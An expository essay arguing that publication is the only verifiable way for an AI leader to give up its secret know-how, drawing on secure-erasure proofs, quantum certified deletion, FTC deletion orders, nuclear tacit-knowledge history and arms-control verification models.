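# Publication as a verifiable way to give up secret AI know-how

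## What secret AI know-how is and what giving it up would mean

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) keep much of their know-how secret, and a company or state that leads the field may owe part of its lead to those secrets. A leader might one day want to give up that advantage and prove to a rival that it has done so. Deleting the secrets would prove little, since the leader could have kept a copy, but a rival could see for itself that they had been published. This is the basis of an argument that publication is the only way to give up secret know-how and let a distrustful rival verify it. No single author appears to have made the whole argument about AI. Its parts come from research on AI security, arms control and technology races. A related idea appears in the 1946 plans for controlling atomic energy, which proposed releasing secret knowledge in stages.

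### What developers keep secret

Know-how means knowledge of how to build and train AI systems. Some of it is written down as code, training recipes and experimental results, and some exists only as people's skill. An algorithmic secret is a piece of this know-how, an unpublished method that gets more capability from the same computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, sorts such methods by whether they apply before and during the main training run, after it, or when the finished model is in use.

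Methods that are still secret can't serve as examples, so the examples here have since been published. An architecture is the design of the network. Two that were once new ideas are the transformer, which today's language models are built on, and the "mixture of experts", in which each piece of input passes through only a few parts of the network. A data mixture is the choice of what to train on, in what proportions and after what filtering. The dataset is a separate asset, and the know-how is knowing how to assemble a good one. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs, and a recipe for it covers the tasks, the method of scoring answers and the settings that keep training stable.

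Knowledge of what does not work is harder to see from outside. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, and noted that this figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. That money paid for much besides failed experiments, so the gap is at best a rough indication of what those experiments cost. Still, someone who received only the final recipe would not learn which alternatives DeepSeek had tried and dropped.

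Secret know-how also includes engineering practice, such as keeping thousands of chips working together, fitting a large model into limited memory, and noticing and rescuing a training run that is going wrong. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and written instructions do not fully convey. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Lohn (2026) gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. They are difficult to build even with stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads.

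These items vary greatly in size. Helen Toner (2026) says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that an algorithmic secret is often only a few sentences long, perhaps just one, and that researchers carry such secrets in their heads from one employer to the next. A complete training pipeline, by contrast, can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The same recipe may also exist in a program, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, all at the same time.

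Outsiders have trouble telling how much know-how is secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that a meaningful part of efficiency gains is proprietary, which suggests that developers have useful methods that others lack. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which studies innovations in openly documented models, acknowledges that it misses any innovations that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept secret.

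### Know-how, weights and chips

Know-how is easy to confuse with two other things that a leading developer guards, its model weights and its chips. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A leading model's weights fill a file of probably several terabytes, by Toner's estimate, and a thief who copied the file could run the model without having trained anything. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and they supply compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. According to press reports in early 2025, DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's "Hopper" chips, worth on the order of $1 billion.

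Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give an invented but realistic example of know-how. A laboratory has developed a training recipe, a specific combination of techniques and settings, that reaches a given level of capability with far less compute than competitors need. One employee pastes the recipe into a chat channel that dozens of colleagues can read, and another downloads it to a laptop. After that, nobody can establish how many copies exist.

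Stolen weights give a rival a single model that is ready for use, whereas stolen know-how lets it build better models, generation after generation, provided it also has the chips, data and engineers to apply that know-how. The RAND study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more helpful. A rival that had obtained the technique before its publication could have improved every language model it went on to train. A developer does not give up its know-how by releasing a model's weights, because the weights reveal only some of the methods behind them and do not amount to instructions for training the next model.

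### Measuring an advantage: the compute multiplier

Developers count compute in operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic on numbers inside a chip. That gives a common scale for methods that otherwise have little in common. A method's compute multiplier is the number of times less compute it needs to reach a given performance:

compute multiplier = compute needed without the method ÷ compute needed with it

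In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a model that costs $10 million to train and can solve 40% of a set of coding tasks. A new method with a multiplier of 2 would cut the cost of reaching the same score to $5 million. (Amodei counts in dollars, which is equivalent to counting compute as long as the price of compute stays fixed.) He writes that every leading company regularly finds such methods, often with multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and every once in a while about 10.

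Small multipliers compound quickly if their effects are independent. Ten methods with a multiplier of 1.2 each would together give 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. A developer could therefore hold a large advantage without any single great secret, and giving up that advantage would mean giving up many modest tricks.

### Two meanings of giving up

A developer that shares its know-how still has it, unlike a state that hands over a warhead. "Giving up" know-how can therefore mean two things. The developer might lose the know-how, so that it could no longer build what it built before. Or it might lose exclusivity, which means it is no longer the only one with the know-how.

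A developer that publishes its know-how, releasing it to anyone who wants it, loses only exclusivity. Suppose a leader and a rival each train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and the leader's secret methods have a combined multiplier of 4. The rival would then need 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the leader's model. If the leader lost its methods, its next model would be no better than the rival's. If it published them and the rival managed to use them all, the rival's next model would be as good as the leader's. Either change would close the fourfold gap, but publication would do so by strengthening the rival, without weakening the leader in absolute terms.

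Exclusivity can also end without anyone deciding to end it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an insight has a "shelf life", which ends when someone else discovers the same thing or a better method replaces it. Some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years, and publishing an insight shortens its shelf life.

Giving up secret know-how differs from the transparency more often asked of AI companies. Toner, for instance, wants developers to disclose the results of safety tests, the goals they train their models to pursue and their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. She notes that these overlap very little with trade secrets, and she opposes forcing US companies to reveal information that would damage their competitiveness. A leader that published its know-how would release the material that her proposals leave protected.

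### Why a leader might do it, and why its word is not enough

A country that leads in AI might give up its lead because it fears how its rival will respond to it. An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, points out that in a race for decisive military technology, the side that falls behind has a strong incentive to launch a preventive attack, which may be its last hope of stopping the other from gaining permanent supremacy. A leader that takes this danger seriously has reason to reassure its rival. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the United States should try to convince Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Chinese government's authority. Closing the gap in know-how would be a more drastic form of reassurance, since it would change what the leader can do as well as what it says it wants.

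A leader might also give up secrets as its side of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models a race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous technology. The paper's precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states with nuclear weapons share civilian nuclear technology with states that promise not to acquire such weapons.

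In the model, the leader shares knowledge because money alone cannot secure a deal. A leader that pays in instalments will stop once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails as well, because the laggard can take the money and carry on racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise. When the prize for coming first is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The leader in the model discloses part of what it knows to the laggard alone. The case for publication relies on the same motive, but the knowledge is disclosed to everyone.

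A frightened rival might be satisfied if it could be sure the leader's know-how was gone. But a rival that wants something in return for its own restraint would gain much less, because it would learn nothing.

In either case it has little reason to believe a bare announcement. A leader that claimed to have destroyed its secrets but kept a copy would keep its lead and also gain whatever its rival conceded in return. Such a claim therefore needs verification, meaning evidence that lets a distrustful party check it without relying on the claimant's word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival,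 also says in its *Summary* of ways to verify agreements on AI development that an agreement has to withstand attempts to cheat.

Most of the tools these researchers propose monitor hardware. Inspectors would count chips, devices would record the traffic between them or the power they draw, and trusted machines would re-run part of the work to check whether it matched what the developer had declared. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies' work. All these methods are meant to reveal what a state is doing with thousands of chips over several months. A rival worried about secret know-how would instead want to find out what the leader knows and whether anyone else knows it too.

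### The argument in four premises

The argument for publication can now be stated in full.

1. **Nobody can show that they have destroyed know-how.** A developer can delete files in front of witnesses, but it cannot prove that no copy survives elsewhere or that its staff have forgotten what they knew.
2. **Others can observe a publication.** A rival can obtain the released material for itself, read it and try out the methods.
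3. **A publisher cannot recover exclusivity once it has published.** It can withdraw a document, but it cannot take back the copies that others have made or what they have learned from them.
4. **No other act combines these properties.** Every other way of giving up a secret advantage either leaves the rival dependent on the leader's word or leaves the leader able to reverse it.

It follows that publication is the only verifiable way to give up the advantage that secret know-how confers. The conclusion is only about exclusivity, because the first premise rules out any proof that the leader no longer has the know-how. The second and third premises are meant to show that publication does what a distrustful rival would require. The claim that publication is the only way depends on the fourth premise, which has to rule out every alternative, including private disclosure to the rival or to an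 international agency. A rival can observe the published material, but this doesn't show whether it contains everything relevant that the leader knows.

A leader could accept all four premises and still think it unwise to publish its secrets, because anyone could read them, not just its rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the choice between spreading such knowledge widely and controlling access to it as highly contested, and they think the answer might change as AI systems acquire new beneficial or dangerous capabilities.

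## Why the destruction of know-how cannot be shown

The first premise of the argument is that nobody can show that they have destroyed know-how. In nuclear disarmament, by contrast, a warhead is a physical object. Inspectors can measure it before technicians take it apart, and they can track the material that comes out.

Secrecy has been the main obstacle to inspecting warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes tests that the US Atomic Energy Commission ran in the 1960s. Officials concluded that checking dismantlement by eye, by radiation detector or by analysis of the material was difficult and perhaps impossible, because even the least intrusive inspection would reveal classified design details. Physicists have since proposed ways to inspect warheads without revealing those details. In 2014 Alexander Glaser and colleagues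 described a test that probes an item with neutrons without inspectors ever measuring the sensitive information. In 2016 Scott Kemp and colleagues described another, which checks an object's shape and composition without revealing either and should expose a fake.

Neither test would show that a state had no other warheads hidden. But a warhead contains plutonium or enriched uranium, which take heavy industry to produce. The workforce that built the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, reached 45,000, according to MacKenzie's essay collection *Knowing Machines*. Copying a method, by contrast, takes a few seconds and leaves the original unchanged. People who have used the method also remember it, and those who have forgotten it can work it out again.

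MacKenzie's history of nuclear weapons has several examples of secrets that survived after written records were given up or destroyed. When wartime collaboration between Britain and the United States ended, the British scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory left their records behind, as agreed, and then helped to compile a working manual from memory. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had taken papers with him, and he remembered the work unusually well because he had been passing it to the Soviet Union. In 1960 two Soviet weapons designers shredded their data on compressing a bomb's core before leaving China, but the Chinese could still read the shreds and use them.

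Owners can also be wrong about where their copies are. After the US government went to court in 1979 to stop a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, a student searching the public shelves of the Los Alamos library found a 1956 report with detailed information on the bomb's design. Officials had declassified the report by mistake. If the government had sworn before then that it held every copy, it would have been sincere but wrong.

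### What a proof of deletion proves

Computer scientists have nevertheless found ways to prove some kinds of deletion. A proof of secure erasure gives an outside party, the verifier, evidence that a device has wiped its memory. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced the first software-only version in 2010. The verifier sends a fresh random value as large as the device's entire memory, and in the simplest version the device must then send it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that stores all of it has no room left for anything else.

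A short calculation shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose the memory holds n bits and the device secretly keeps k bits of its old contents. It has only n − k bits left in which to store a random value of n bits, so it must guess what it could not store. Its chance of returning the right value is at most

2ⁿ⁻ᵏ ÷ 2ⁿ = 2⁻ᵏ

A device that kept just 40 bits, enough for five characters of text, would pass about once in a trillion attempts.

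A proof of secure memory erasure is strong, but it covers only one device at one moment. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines erasure as successful if, at some step in the procedure, the contents of the device's memory equal a value that the verifier holds and that is as large as the device's writable memory. The verifier also has to know how much memory the device has, since an undeclared extra chip could hold the old data throughout.

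Later researchers have reduced the amount of data the procedure must send and made cheating harder. In 2011 Stefan Dziembowski and colleagues replaced the huge random value with a short one, from which the device must compute enough data to fill its memory and then quickly answer questions about it. The work grows with the square of the memory's size, so a thousand times more memory requires about a million times more work. A device can also cheat by having a second machine answer for it, and most designs assume that the device has no such outside help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and presents three procedures proven secure even when other machines help the device.

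Even these procedures can't rule out a copy made before the erasure. An accomplice could keep the old data on another disk while the tested device erased everything and passed. A rival would have to test every device that had ever held the know-how, and would need a way to know that the list was complete. An algorithmic secret that is only a sentence long could also be kept on paper, where no device test would find it.

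Quantum physics offers a stronger guarantee that also covers copying. Someone who holds an ordinary encrypted file can copy it before deleting it, so the deletion doesn't prove that no copy remains. But nobody can, in general, copy an unknown quantum state. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, Broadbent and Islam (2019) use this fact to build a form of encryption in which the holder of a message can prove that the message is gone. They compare it to a locked safe. If Alice gives Bob the safe but keeps the key, and Bob returns the safe unopened, he can no longer learn what was inside, even if he later obtains the key.

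In the quantum version, Bob makes a measurement that destroys the message and sends Alice the results as a certificate, instead of sending back anything like the safe. Alice checks the certificate against her record of how she prepared the states. According to *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022), once the deletion has succeeded, the message stays hidden from Bob even if he learns the secret key. Broadbent and Islam say that current technology is good enough for this, because honest users only need to prepare and measure single quantum bits.

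Their scheme requires Alice to send quantum states to Bob. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Bob, and to a version in which they communicate over ordinary channels. In later work by Dakshita Khurana and James Bartusek, the message stays hidden even from someone who goes on to acquire unlimited computing power.

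All these schemes protect a message that the holder has never read. The sender must have encrypted it under such a scheme from the start, and the holder must not have the key until he has deleted the message. An AI developer, however, wrote the information itself, keeps it on ordinary disks and has read it many times. Encoding a file in quantum states now would not remove the ordinary copies that already exist. Even if a developer kept new discoveries in quantum form from the start, its researchers would have to read them to use them, and no certificate would cover what they remembered.

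### Deletion by order

Regulators have faced a smaller version of this problem. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with Everalbum, the developer of a photo app. The agency alleged that the company had misled people about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos and videos of users who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those files and the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' uploads.

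Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this an important course correction in a statement quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. Earlier settlements had let companies keep technology that got much of its value from improperly obtained data. In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar requirement on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, over data collected from children.

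As evidence, Everalbum had to submit a compliance report after one year. The agency promised to make the report public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. That would let outsiders read what the company claimed, but not check whether a copy survived. A regulator can accept this weakness because it can demand documents, question employees and seek penalties if the report turns out to be false. Rival states have no such authority over each other, so a leader's report would give its rival only the leader's own claim.

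The settlement also left the company's know-how intact. Everalbum had to delete particular models and algorithms, but its engineers could still remember how they had built them. According to FTC announcements, the company also had to get users' express consent before applying facial recognition to their photos, so it could still build a new system from photos it had permission to use.

### How know-how gets lost

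However, people sometimes lose know-how even when they are trying to keep it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that people could lose even the know-how to build an atomic bomb. They contend that builders need tacit knowledge as well as public information, so they reject the usual view that too much is public for anyone to uninvent nuclear weapons. If design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the people with this tacit knowledge would die without passing it on. Their successors would have diagrams and perhaps old weapons to study, but in an important sense they would have to invent the bomb again.

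Much of the evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. They said a new designer with a suitable background in physics needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. These designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but regarded them as approximations. A prediction counted as pretty good if it came within 25% of the energy a test explosion released. Experienced designers knew which parts of a program to trust. One had tried to write that knowledge down in a classified textbook and found he could not.

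Manufacturing also depended on skill. One step in bonding metal parts required workers to remove all the oxide from a surface. The manufacturers tried several instruments for judging when the surface was clean, but none matched the human eye, which could see when the metal turned shiny and then slightly hazy.

The spread of nuclear weapons also suggests that know-how is hard to pass on. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from Fuchs, but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. British engineers could not stop the bomb's explosive parts from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. US officials have said that China gave Pakistan a complete, tested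 design, and that Pakistan then needed several years to make it work.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge limits to this evidence. Many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress the importance of the experience that testing provided, though the few who supported a ban did not deny that experience mattered. Development times are also poor evidence of how hard the design work was, since most countries had to produce the nuclear material at the same time and some spent far more than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that reinvention would be easier than invention, because later builders would know that a bomb was possible, could learn relevant skills in the nuclear power industry, and might get by with a cruder design.

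Their argument is compatible with Jonathan Schell's view that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons cannot be erased from the world, because a country can lose the ability to use knowledge that is still in its libraries. *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back*, from Foreign Policy In Focus, contrasts Schell's view with a paper by Ford, who warns that relearning weapons design after a long absence can be very hard. Ford was addressing a proposal that disarmed states could deter one another by being ready to rebuild their arsenals, which works only if they are able to rebuild them.

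In 2009 GAO, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in nuclear warheads. NNSA, which maintains the country's warheads, needed Fogbank for a programme it began in 2000 to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. It had last made the material years earlier and had kept few records of the process in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left, and NNSA had dismantled the old factory, apart from a small pilot plant.

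The agency built a new factory and tried to relearn the process, but in March 2007 it found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, made up of $22 million for solving the production problems, $23 million for developing a substitute and $24 million for keeping the assembly plant ready while it waited. Forgetting was only part of the trouble, because the new factory had also opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, and that halved the time for relearning the process.

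"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", an article in a journal published by Los Alamos, tells the story. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which recommends the article, sums up its technical lesson with the joke "It's the impurity, stupid!" A written recipe can easily leave out a detail like an impurity, because its writers may not have known that the impurity mattered.

### Why a real loss is still hard to demonstrate

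These cases show that know-how can disappear, but the first premise fails only if the owner of the know-how can also show a rival that it is gone. This is much harder, because people can prove they have a skill by using it, but can only demonstrate its loss by trying and failing, which anyone can do on purpose. Suppose an AI developer claimed to have lost its efficient training methods and trained a model in front of a rival's inspectors to prove it. If the model turned out badly, the inspectors would not know whether the developer had forgotten its methods or chosen not to use them.

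Fogbank shows that even people on the same side can disagree about whether know-how has been lost. The agency rejected GAO's account in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It insisted that it had neither lost the recipe nor forgotten how to make the material, and it blamed the ordinary difficulties of starting a new production line, made worse by retirements. But according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the article from Los Alamos, one of the agency's own laboratories, had said that the agency had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of Fogbank. Part of this dispute is about the word "lost", since everyone agreed that the experienced staff had gone. Still, a foreign rival could hardly expect to settle the question, since it would have less access than a congressional auditor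 and more reason for suspicion.

The owner may not know whether its know-how has survived either. At the start of the W76 programme, the agency shelved its search for a substitute for Fogbank because it had made the material before and was confident that it could do so again. It found out that it was wrong only when it tried. MacKenzie describes something similar among weapons designers during a pause in US nuclear testing that began in 1958. As some senior colleagues left, those who remained came to trust their computer programs more. When testing resumed, an experiment showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. If a rival had interviewed those designers during the pause, they might have reported honestly that their skills were intact. Interviews are therefore weak evidence of whether know-how has survived, because staff may lie or be mistaken about what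 they remember.

MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest another way for nuclear states to reassure one another. They expect that after a long enough break, rebuilding an arsenal would take considerable effort, even for a country that had kept detailed records. In a world with open skies, open borders and sophisticated intelligence agencies, one could begin to imagine other countries detecting the attempt before it succeeded, especially if it required new plutonium or uranium. Those countries could then rely on being warned of an attempt to recover the knowledge, and would not need proof that it had gone.

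For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to monitor chips and large training runs, as most proposals for verifying AI agreements already do. This could reveal that a developer that had shut down was starting again. It would be much less useful against a developer that stayed in business and claimed only to have stopped using certain methods. That developer would still have its chips, its engineers and a legitimate reason to train models. It might be able to return to an abandoned method by changing a few lines of code, and inspectors would see the same machines doing what looked like the same work.

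### Whether disbanding a team would help

A leader could go beyond a promise by breaking up the team that held the know-how. A rival could watch the laboratory close and see its researchers take other jobs. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means taking apart the whole system behind the weapons, including its materials, skills and institutions. The erosion of tacit knowledge is one part of that process. On this view, each step makes recovery slower, but no single step proves that a country has lost its capability.

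Disbanding a team would matter most where its know-how depends on people working together. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that weapons designers' judgement was partly collective, because colleagues reviewed every design at length before it went into production. Keeping a training run stable across thousands of chips may depend on a team in the same way. If the team were disbanded, each member would keep only part of its know-how.

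A short algorithmic secret would easily survive the disbanding of the team, because every member could remember it and the written records would be just as easy to hide as before. The leader could also rehire people, perhaps under another company's name. Those who worked elsewhere would take their knowledge with them, so disbanding might spread the secrets instead of destroying them. If some joined the rival, the leader would lose its exclusivity, but only because the rival had learned the secrets.

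Forgetting is also slow compared with the pace of AI research. The Fogbank process went unused for roughly a decade, and MacKenzie and Spinardi consider a gap of two generations. Most AI secrets stay valuable for only weeks or perhaps years, so they would become worthless long before the people who knew them forgot them. Disbanding a team is therefore partial evidence. It shows that the leader can't use its know-how as quickly as before, which a worried rival might value, but it can't show that the know-how is gone or that the team won't re-form.

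### Finding a lost method again

Even if a developer erased every copy of a method and everyone who knew it forgot it, the developer could still try to rediscover it. In the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran a secret exercise called the Nth Country Experiment to see whether a few capable physicists could design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified information alone. It chose three young researchers because they knew little about nuclear weapons. They produced a design, as the title of Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* indicates.

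A design on paper is far from a working bomb, and the nuclear programmes that MacKenzie and Spinardi studied struggled mostly with practical engineering. An algorithmic secret is much closer to a finished product. Once someone has worked out the method, a developer that has chips, data and engineers only needs to write the code and test it. The engineering practice around a method could take longer to recover, since it is the part that resembles Fogbank.

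A developer looking for its own lost method would also have a head start over the people who first found it, because it would know that the method existed, what it was for and roughly how well it had worked. Soviet scientists had this kind of knowledge from Fuchs and from an official American history published in 1945, which gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. A developer might also remember which experiments had failed, even if it had destroyed the recipe that worked.

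AI systems that can do research would make the search faster still, because they can propose variations, run experiments and compare results without waiting for a person. How much faster is unknown, as there appears to be no published test of how quickly an AI system can recover a method its developer has discarded. As a hypothetical example, if a method took twelve months to find, knowing that it existed halved the search, and AI systems made the remaining work four times as fast, the developer would have the method back in about six weeks.

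AI systems might also make tacit knowledge harder to lose. MacKenzie and Spinardi observe that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as people build their skills into machines. If an AI system learned to rescue failing training runs, for instance, some of the skill engineers now carry in their heads would exist in its weights, which anyone with access can copy. A developer that deleted its recipes but kept the system would still have part of its know-how.

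Iraq's nuclear weapons programme gives reason to doubt that machines can replace experience so easily. From the mid-1970s Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs for it, but by 1991 it still had no bomb. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had cut off one possible source of plutonium, but the programme also lacked skilled people, and the equipment did not make up for that. The comparison holds for AI systems only if they also need an expert to use them well. They might not, because an AI system, unlike a furnace, might learn how to run experiments.

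To the extent that AI systems can rediscover erased methods, proof of destruction would be worth less, even if someone found a way to provide it. A leader could erase a method, prove that it had done so, and rediscover it within weeks. Its rival would then be behind again and might not know it. A rival that had been given the method would not need to worry about the leader rediscovering it.

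## What publication proves and what it can leave out

The argument's second and third premises are that others can observe a publication and that the publisher cannot take it back. Both hold up well for whatever the leader publishes, but the leader may have withheld something.

### What an observer learns

If a leading developer posts its training code, data recipes and records of experiments on a public website, a rival's engineers can confirm that the material is available by downloading it. They don't have to rely on the developer's honesty.

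The rival's engineers do not yet know whether the published method works. The leader might have published a method it had already abandoned, or changed one setting so that training fails. The engineers can check for themselves by training two small models, one with the method and one without, and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same score. Most serious rivals could run this test at a thousandth of the leader's scale, although a method can help small models more than large ones, or the reverse.

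The leader cannot undo publication by taking down the website later, but it could reverse many other concessions. For example, if it let the rival use its best model through an online service, it could switch off access at any time.

Trade-secret law also distinguishes losing knowledge from losing exclusivity. *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 US Supreme Court decision, concerned health, safety and environmental data on pesticides. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million developing the data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its products. The company objected to a law that let the agency disclose much of the data to the public and use it when considering competitors' applications.

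The court held that trade secrets of this kind can be property, and that an owner who discloses a secret publicly loses the property right. It accepted that Monsanto could still use disclosed data to develop new products or register old ones abroad, but considered this irrelevant because the right was valuable only while competitors lacked the data. In much the same way, a leader that publishes its training methods can still use them but loses the advantage of keeping them from competitors.

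The legal comparison is limited in two ways. First, a court can treat a secret as lost even if no competitor has learned to use it, whereas an AI rival cares about using it. Second, publication does not end every legal means of excluding others. Patents require inventors to publish their inventions and in return let them stop others from using those inventions for a limited time. A leader could therefore publish a method and sue companies that adopted it. A rival state could ignore the patent at home, but its companies might have trouble selling the results abroad. To give up exclusivity fully, the leader would also have to waive its patents, which it could do in a public licence.

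### Why inspection exposes secrets

Arms inspectors often learn more than they need to. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned missiles also sees how the base is defended. The other side needs to see enough to tell whether the state is cheating, but if it sees too much, it may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement.

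Coe and Vaynman set this out in a model of two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other monitors it. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, which limits the reward the other state can offer for compliance. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with new weapons than if it were punished, and k is the cost of the effort.

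With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 4 and the left-hand side is 1 + 9τ, so monitors need at least a one in three chance of detecting an effort. If inspections that thorough would also show the monitoring state how to win a war, no deal is possible.

Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and the United States invaded in 2003. They attribute the obstruction to fear of a coup. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Senior American officials read his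 refusals as evidence that he was still hiding weapons programmes.

Sometimes negotiators can soften the trade-off. In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. It later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union also came to see inspections as less dangerous than it had thought, and the two sides signed a treaty.

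Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the trade-off to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China must declare every AI training run above a set amount of compute. To check a declaration, monitors might ask for records of the chips, the connections between them, the network traffic and the training work itself. They could then learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, or how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Daley thinks AI makes the problem worse, because software that is good at spotting a hidden training run is also good at drawing other conclusions from the same data. He expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, this leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access.

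Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is for monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what the monitors collected. He calls it a conjecture that this could work against a hostile state. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic. Cryptographers have found ways to run an agreed program on private data so that the other side sees only the result and can confirm that it is correct. The non-profit OpenMined has demonstrated such an exchange with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. But Harack would not rely on today's commercial versions to protect state secrets against a determined attack by the United States or China.

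Publication avoids the trade-off for the material it covers. The leader has already decided to let its rival learn the method, so a rival that studies every line of code learns nothing the leader was still trying to protect. Publication is still risky for the leader, because the leader is deliberately strengthening its rival for any future contest, which is just what Coe and Vaynman's inspected states fear. Inspectors looking for unpublished methods might also come across the leader's remaining secrets, including its weights, its defences against hackers and any military uses of its systems.

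### When silence counts as evidence

A rival that has read everything the leader published still has to work out what the leader left out. Milgrom (1981) studies a similar problem in *Good News and Bad News*, using a model he calls a persuasion game. A salesman knows several facts about his product and wants the customer to buy as much as possible. He can withhold any fact but cannot misstate it, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the lie. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the customer's decision.

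Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the salesman knows the number, and the customer pays according to the quality she expects. If every salesman stayed silent, she would expect the average, 5.5, so a salesman whose product scored 6 or more would do better by revealing the score. Once those salesmen reveal their scores, the customer expects a silent salesman's product to score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 reveal theirs too. By the same reasoning, a salesman with a 3 reveals his score, and then so does one with a 2. Only a salesman with a 1 has no reason to reveal his score, so the customer can infer it from his silence.

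Milgrom says Sanford Grossman had already made essentially the same argument. If the argument applied to AI, a leader would find it hard to keep anything back. If a rival knew the leader had exactly ten secret methods and saw it publish nine, the rival would assume the missing method was very valuable. A leader with only a minor trick left would therefore publish that too.

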